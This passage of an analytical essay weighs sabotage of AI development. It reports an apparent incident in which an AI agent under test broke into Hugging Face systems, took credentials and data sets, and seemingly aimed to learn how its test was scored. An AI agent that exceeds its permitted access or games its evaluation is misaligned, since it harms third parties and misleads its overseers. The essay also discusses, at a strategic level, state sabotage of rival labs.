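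Intelligence services sometimes hire petty criminals, so the boy's age does not rule out foreign involvement. But no public evidence connects him to a foreign service, and an ordinary murder is by far the more likely explanation. Ehsanian had worked with Iran's defense ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020 and specialized in AI and wireless networks. Ben Ari's summary of his career does not suggest that any Iranian project depended on him, so even if Israel were responsible, his death would be a poor example of a killing that delayed a program. But Israel has killed so many Iranian scientists that Iranians may readily believe it killed this one too, and their government could use that belief to justify a reprisal.

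### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The attack turned out that month not to have come from a state. The intruder had gained access to some internal data sets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site, but the break-in could easily have looked like preparation for tampering with them. Anyone who could alter those models would reach many developers at once.

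Hugging Face's announcement did not say whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during a test of its own models. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI had learned this almost by accident. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. OpenAI then brought in the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. METR concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

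Nobody seems to have publicly blamed a foreign government during those five days, so the problem was an unknown origin more than mistaken blame. Stuxnet's origin took years to establish. This attack was traced much faster, but only because the company responsible noticed its role and admitted it. If OpenAI had denied involvement on 16 July, it would have been wrong even if it was being honest. A government asked about a similar attack by its own companies' agents could make the same honest mistake, and a rival already expecting sabotage would have little reason to believe its denial.

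Accidents of this kind also give real saboteurs a new excuse. A government that got caught could blame an AI agent that had escaped from a test, and the claim would be hard to disprove. This might sometimes help keep the peace in the way Carson describes, because a victim that preferred not to retaliate could accept the story.

### What a delay of weeks is worth

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause, which the company announced on 18 August 2026, covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its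 new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A leading developer can therefore stop important work for two weeks and still release a major model soon afterwards. Nobody outside the company knows how much earlier the model would have appeared without the pause, so the delay is as uncertain as the delays in Iran. An attack that stopped the same work for two weeks would probably set the developer back further. OpenAI chose when to stop and knew why, but a victim of hidden sabotage would first have to find out what was wrong and then check everything else the attacker might have touched.

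How much a two-week delay helps a rival depends on how far behind it is. A rival six months behind would need about 13 such delays to catch up, and the victim would be better prepared for each one. If the rival is only a month behind, one delay closes half of the gap. These estimates assume that the rival keeps working at full speed, which it may not if the victim retaliates, as teams often did in the exercises Abecassis reports. If a trailing developer learns from the leader's published models, delaying the leader would also delay the follower.

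A delay of a few weeks would matter more during the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. If progress were ten times faster than today, a two-week delay would set the leader back as much as a 20-week delay does now. A short delay might also be enough for a government that only wanted time to negotiate. The case for sabotaging AI depends on there being a period when a few weeks matter this much, and on the attacker recognizing it.

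The attacker would also need working access at that moment. Stuxnet's first attack was probably fragile even at Natanz, which relied on the same basic type of centrifuge for years. AI companies replace their chips, software and training methods far more often. Access obtained today may not work in a year, and testing it on the rival's systems risks revealing it. A government saving its best sabotage for the end of the race would have to keep breaking in, and the rival could discover any of those intrusions.
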